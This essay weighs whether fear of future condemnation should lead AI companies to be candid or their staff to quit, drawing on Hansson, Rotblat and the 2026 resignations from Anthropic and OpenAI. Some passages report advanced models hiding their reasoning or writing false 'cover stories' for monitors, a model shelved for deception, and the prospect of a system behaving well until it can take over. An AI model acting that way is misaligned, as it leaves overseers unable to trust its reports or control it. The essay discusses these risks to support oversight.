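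The scheme depends on dangerous systems showing early signs of danger. If only one in ten did, a company that created a $2 billion risk would pay $200 million on average, and the court would have to multiply the award by ten to make up the difference. If a system behaved perfectly until it was strong enough to take over, its makers would never pay any damages. Public blame has the same limit. Nobody would be left to condemn the makers after extinction. People can compensate by condemning near misses more severely, but only if near misses happen and somebody reports them.

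### What informed survivors would say

In a version of the Noah story in e-flux's *Nothing but the End to Come?*, Noah tells a crowd that he is mourning them and that they died "Tomorrow." He explains that he has to mourn in advance because nobody will be left to remember after the flood.

Critics of the race could treat condemnation the same way, by asking what informed survivors would say about an extinction if there could be any. Extinction would then have hypothetical judges, so a higher risk of it would no longer improve the companies' chances of avoiding condemnation.

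The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed a version of this idea for risky decisions in general in *Hypothetical Retrospection* (2007). You imagine looking back on a choice from each future it might lead to, especially those in which it would be hardest to defend, and ask whether it was acceptable given what you knew when you made it. If possible, you pick an option that is acceptable from every future. For futures in which you are no longer around to reason, Hansson suggests imagining an evaluator who shares your moral standards.

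Under this method, a bad outcome is not enough to condemn a decision, because the evaluator must also consider the other futures that were possible. Hansson's example is a factory owner who buys an expensive fire alarm for a temporary building that never catches fire. The owner was still right to buy it, because there might have been a fire. An AI company could likewise tell an imagined survivor that its system might have cured cancer, or that a more careless rival was about to build one. A government that paused AI would have to justify the pause to an evaluator from a future in which the danger was imaginary and patients died waiting for cures.

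Hansson thinks that adding up expected benefits often fails this test. Companies seldom defend a fatal accident by saying that the plan was beneficial overall. They usually say they should have done more, or blame somebody else. These responses may be partly public relations, but it is hard to imagine anyone telling the last survivors of an AI catastrophe that the odds had been good.

The obvious objection is that this is no longer a forecast. Hansson's evaluator deliberately uses the values we hold now, because only those bind us when we decide. Real later generations may have other values, and we could be wrong about what they will think. The opinion of imagined survivors is our own moral judgment, so a critic who says they would condemn the race is only saying that the race is wrong.

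I think the objection is correct. Hansson considers a similar complaint, that picturing hindsight adds nothing to thinking directly about the choice, and replies that it makes people reason more seriously and concretely. That may be true, but Hansson had no data from people using the method. The drawbridge experiment also suggests a danger, because people who picture a disaster vividly may start to believe it was always likely.

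Imagining how survivors would judge the race does not settle the dispute between the companies and their critics. The survivors Yudkowsky and Soares imagine would condemn everyone who helped build superintelligence, while those Amodei imagines might excuse a careful company that could not have stopped the others. To decide between them, we would have to know how large the risk was and whether a joint halt was possible, and the two sides already disagree about both.

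## Whether predicted condemnation should guide conduct now

Nobody in the AI companies knows how the race will end, so nobody there knows how later generations will judge it. A prediction of condemnation might still guide people by alerting them to a wrong they have stopped noticing, helping them see past their own interests, or making them worry about their reputations. In 2026 the question became practical for people inside the companies, who had to decide whether to stay.

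### A wrong that insiders miss

Suppose a friend predicts that your teacher will fail your essay. If the friend only read the essay and thought it was bad, the prediction adds nothing to that opinion. You learn something new if the friend knows which essays the teacher failed last year.

The most serious objection to relying on this forecast is that treating it as a further reason to stop counts the same reasons twice. Most people who predict that later generations will condemn the AI race do so because they think it is wrong and expect others to come to agree.

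The objection is mostly right, but it depends on which verdict people are predicting. Suppose you think the race is equally likely to be wrong or justified. After a survivable catastrophe, people would probably condemn it either way, perhaps with a 95% chance if it was wrong and 85% if it was justified. Leaving aside what the catastrophe itself would tell you about the risk, their verdict would raise your confidence that the race was wrong only from 50% to

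0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 53%.

After a success, few people would condemn the race. If the chance was 18% for a wrong race and 2% for a justified one, their verdict would raise your confidence to

0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.02) = 90%.

These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases would remain under most reasonable changes to them. Disapproval from people who had gained by a gamble would be strong evidence that it was wrong, but the anger of bereaved people is only weak evidence. A critic who offers the forecast as evidence therefore has to explain why people would condemn a race that went well.

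It is also unclear what today's insiders are missing. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, admitted to "motivated reasoning" in an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He had told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a fix in time. Few people at Anthropic could tell themselves that now, when its head of alignment science publicly puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. They may instead be missing how much choice they have. Jacob Coxon said in TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* that colleagues accepted the race as a fact and thought the best they could do was "put their head down" and make their own work safe. Yet more than a thousand insiders signed a letter asking for the means to slow down, and historians might wonder why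 they all felt so powerless.

### A check on self-interest

People who stand to gain from a project are good at finding reasons for it. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Anthropic hoped to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. An employee who owns shares could test their reasons for doing the job by imagining explaining them to someone fifty years from now who owns none.

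That person does not have to live in the future, since a neighbor who owns no shares would do. Later generations may not be impartial either, because many may owe their health to AI. But someone from another time would at least not share an AI company's habits of thought. Coxon told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. Those fears may seem obvious to everyone at the company and still need defending to an outsider.

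The same test applies to critics. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and he writes in his letter that it lacks time and people. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. He is asking researchers to leave organizations that compete with his own for staff. That is a reason to examine his argument closely, but not to reject it.

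### How people want to be remembered

People seem to behave somewhat differently when they think about their legacy. In *How Will I Be Remembered?*, Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015) found that people who cared more about leaving a good legacy also did more for the environment. That might only mean that conscientious people care about both, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They recruited 312 Americans online and had half begin by writing a short essay about their legacy (Pacific Standard, *He Was a Fine Man—He Recycled*). That half then gave more to an environmental charity, said they intended to do more for the environment, and believed more strongly in climate change.

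The effect on belief is a little worrying, because thinking about one's own reputation provides no evidence about whether the climate is changing. If the wish for a good legacy can change what people believe, an executive who hopes to be remembered for curing cancer may find it easier to believe that AI is safe.

A much larger study of climate messages suggests that the effect on behavior is limited. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested eleven approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Asking people to write a letter to a member of a future generation raised support for climate policies by just 2.6%, the largest increase from any approach. None of the eleven persuaded people to do more of a dull task that paid for planting trees. Giving up a career in AI is much harder than that, and neither study tested people with billions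 of dollars at stake.

People who care about their reputation also have a reason to look good without acting well. An executive can publish a thoughtful essay about the danger, which future historians will quote, and go on building, which is much easier than stopping. People who expect historians to read their files may also stop writing things down, as officials at the Bureau of Mines avoided the word "lead" in their letters. The best protection is to make good conduct harder to fake, for example by requiring companies to keep records, report incidents and let outsiders check them.

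The incentive to avoid later condemnation is weakest against extinction, which would leave nobody to remember the executives. But employees, voters, investors and courts can blame the companies now, while blame can still affect what happens. Yoshua Bengio did so at the UN Security Council in September, saying that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

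### Conduct that people would condemn in any case

Another objection is that both sides can claim later generations will agree with them. Sundar Pichai expects people to remember a golden age, and Marc Andreessen thinks that those who slow AI down are the killers. Fear of future blame could lead a legislator to support either a ban or a subsidy. The forecast is more useful for identifying conduct that people would condemn whether AI cures cancer, causes a disaster or turns out to be ordinary. The obvious candidates are concealment, acting without consent and ignoring warnings.

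When people learn that a danger was hidden from those who had to bear it, they reliably condemn the concealment. A presidential committee condemned the secrecy around the plutonium injections, in which the Atomic Energy Commission hid what it had done from the patients themselves, although the committee found no evidence that the injections had injured anyone. But people do not condemn every secret. President Kennedy hid his promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, a concession that helped to end the Cuban missile crisis, and most Americans still admire him.

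Coxon told TIME that people at Anthropic openly debated the risks he feared, while OpenAI was more guarded, partly because its staff leaked so much. He found it harder to tell what OpenAI's executives really thought.

The companies may soon have more to hide. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on November 24 that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That might prevent some misuse, but outside researchers could no longer buy access to the strongest models and look for faults, so the public would depend on the companies and a few evaluators to learn what had gone wrong. An unreleased model was involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Mills' sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their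 reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, a company could mislead the public without knowing it.

More than 400 scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called in October for an international AI regulator and for companies to disclose AI breaches (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). A company that wants to avoid condemnation in every possible future could start publishing its breaches without waiting for the regulator or its rivals.

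Lack of consent does not pass the test by itself. Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* reported that Bengio called humanity a guinea pig in an experiment with AI. But people don't condemn the physicists of the Large Hadron Collider, who never asked permission either, and the heart surgery experiment suggests that imposing a risk on others bothers people mainly when it ends badly. AI companies cannot ask eight billion people for consent as easily as doctors could have asked their hospital patients, but they can accept a government's power to refuse. If they spend money to keep governments from having that power, the lack of consent will be harder to excuse as a practical problem.

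How we judge people who ignore warnings depends even more on the outcome. We think badly of those who ignored Alice Hamilton on leaded gasoline, but few people blame a country that did nothing about the year 2000 bug and had no trouble. President Ford heeded a warning about swine flu, and people remember his vaccination campaign as a blunder.

Ignoring one's own warning is worse, because it can amount to breaking a promise, as the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments argued about agencies that ignored their own rules. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) noted that Anthropic had removed a pledge to halt development of its models if it failed to control their risks. Anthropic removed it openly, so it did not deceive anybody. Still, such a pledge matters only when keeping it requires a sacrifice, and later generations may give the company little credit for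 withdrawing it before it had to be kept.

### Does any of this mean stopping?

A company could publish every breach, keep every promise and accept a government veto while still building stronger AI. It can therefore correct most of the conduct that people would condemn in any case without leaving the race. Predicted condemnation is a good reason for companies to be candid, but a much weaker reason for them to stop building.

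However, candor might lead to stopping, because a government that learned of every escape and deception in an AI laboratory might act, as New York City did against leaded gasoline. An executive who says the company can be completely open and keep the same pace is predicting that the public will tolerate what it learns.

A simpler argument concerns reputation. A company that builds frontier AI risks condemnation after a catastrophe, and a little even after a success, while one that withdraws risks hardly any. Andreessen may call delay murder, but people seldom blame a particular firm for a medicine it chose not to develop. Anyone who wanted only to avoid condemnation should therefore leave the industry now.

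But this is also a reason to distrust the argument. A doctor who resigns from a badly run hospital avoids blame for what happens there, but the patients may be worse off. If Amodei is right that careful companies make the race safer, those that leave to protect their reputations do harm that nobody will trace to them. If he is wrong, they should leave because they are endangering people. Either way, their future reputation doesn't settle what they ought to do.

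### Joseph Rotblat

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, began working on an atomic bomb in Britain because he feared that Germany would build one. At Los Alamos he came to doubt that his presence was justified, but he stayed because, as he recalled in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. Toward the end of 1944 he learned that they had given up long before, so he resigned and went back to England. He based that decision on what he knew about Germany, without needing to predict how anyone would remember the bomb.

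*Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the history of Pugwash, the scientists' movement against nuclear weapons that he helped to found, describes what happened when he left the bomb project. Security officials had a thick file of spying allegations against him, and his belongings disappeared on the train journey home. He was forbidden to tell his colleagues why he was going, so he could not persuade any of them to follow him. In a 1985 article he recalled why others had stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity, as they wanted to see whether the bomb would work before they joined any debate about it. Some thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers.

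The first test took place about seven months after Rotblat resigned, and there is no sign that his absence delayed it. In 1995 he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the Pugwash organization. Holdren's *Retrospective* quotes the citation, which honored his efforts to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in international affairs, so the prize rewarded fifty years of campaigning more than a single resignation. People admire him for leaving, but they do not generally condemn the physicists who stayed. His case gives a safety researcher no reason to think that later generations will despise everyone who remains at OpenAI.

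Rotblat's example shows how to take the race defence seriously. He worked on the bomb for a reason that evidence could disprove, and he left when it did. People who work on AI because a rival might get there first could ask what evidence would persuade them that their reason no longer held. That question is harder to answer than it was in 1944, because the rivals plainly exist. But the defence also assumes that the rivals would refuse to stop together, and a serious offer from China or a binding proposal in Congress would test that assumption.

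### The people who left in 2026

Coxon told TIME that he left Anthropic in September because "it's obvious that things are speeding up" and because they are not under control. He mentioned hindsight only when the magazine asked whether he regretted his work. He said he definitely did, but that the world had looked very different three years earlier. When he urged other researchers to think again, he told them to consider what the next few years would "actually feel like" for them, and did not mention how later generations would judge them.

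His criticism of Anthropic was also more limited than his most quoted lines suggest. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast competitors, but he thought pressure to race would lead people to skip steps in overseeing the models. He wants the leading companies to at least agree not to speed up recursive self-improvement. According to Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'*, he said a temporary halt to improving models might be necessary in extreme circumstances.

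Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which is good evidence that he meant what he said, though the equity he still has in OpenAI makes it imperfect. Unlike Rotblat, he could explain himself, and his post had drawn more than 115 million views by the next day. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023. The companies kept building after each warning.

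David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later. He had spent three and a half years there and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic*, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems get stronger. Chen (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* that he wants frontier AI companies to take the kind of care that nuclear power plants do, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

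Nuclear plants still produce electricity, so Robinson's comparison is an argument for building AI slowly, under strict rules. The argument does not depend on predicting what later generations will think, because if each failure is larger than the last, the method is already bad.

Bengio's letter, published five days after Robinson's essay, comes closer to a judgment in hindsight. He wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened to people who warned them much earlier. He also writes that he found it unbearable to leave the future of his children and grandchildren to chance, but he doesn't mention whether they will think well of him. Concern for their future is a better reason to act than wanting their approval, because it would be just as strong if they never learned what he had done.

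### The people who stay

Bengio says he is not judging people who stay at the AI companies, and he accepts that there are "real reasons to continue", since insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, and he rejects the argument that the United States or any one company must get there first. He concludes that people who truly put safety first should leave.

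Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed because he believed that Anthropic "is trying its best". Staff who stay can also help stop a dangerous model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after testers found deception in it, and if everyone who worried about deception had resigned, people who worried less would have run those tests.

Even a small effect would matter enormously. If one researcher's work lowered the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, the expected gain would be

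8,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 80,000 lives.

A researcher's work could lower the risk from frontier AI enough to save an expected 80,000 lives. Nobody would ever know, so historians would not credit the researcher. But if the work mainly made dangerous models easier to sell, it could speed up the race and raise the risk by the same amount. The researcher has to judge which is happening, and an employer who profits from the work is not the best source of advice.

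More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees did not believe the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety or had lost touch with how serious the risks were. The sources were anonymous, and alarmed people may be more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article is better evidence that the fear exists than of how common it is. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

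The employees reportedly fear loss of control and worry about their bosses' priorities. They can act on those fears without predicting future opinion, but Bengio's confession suggests how easily people can explain them away while they enjoy the work. An employee who decides to stay could write down today what would be reason enough to leave, such as the company releasing a model that its own safety staff wanted to hold back, and give the note to a friend who works somewhere else.
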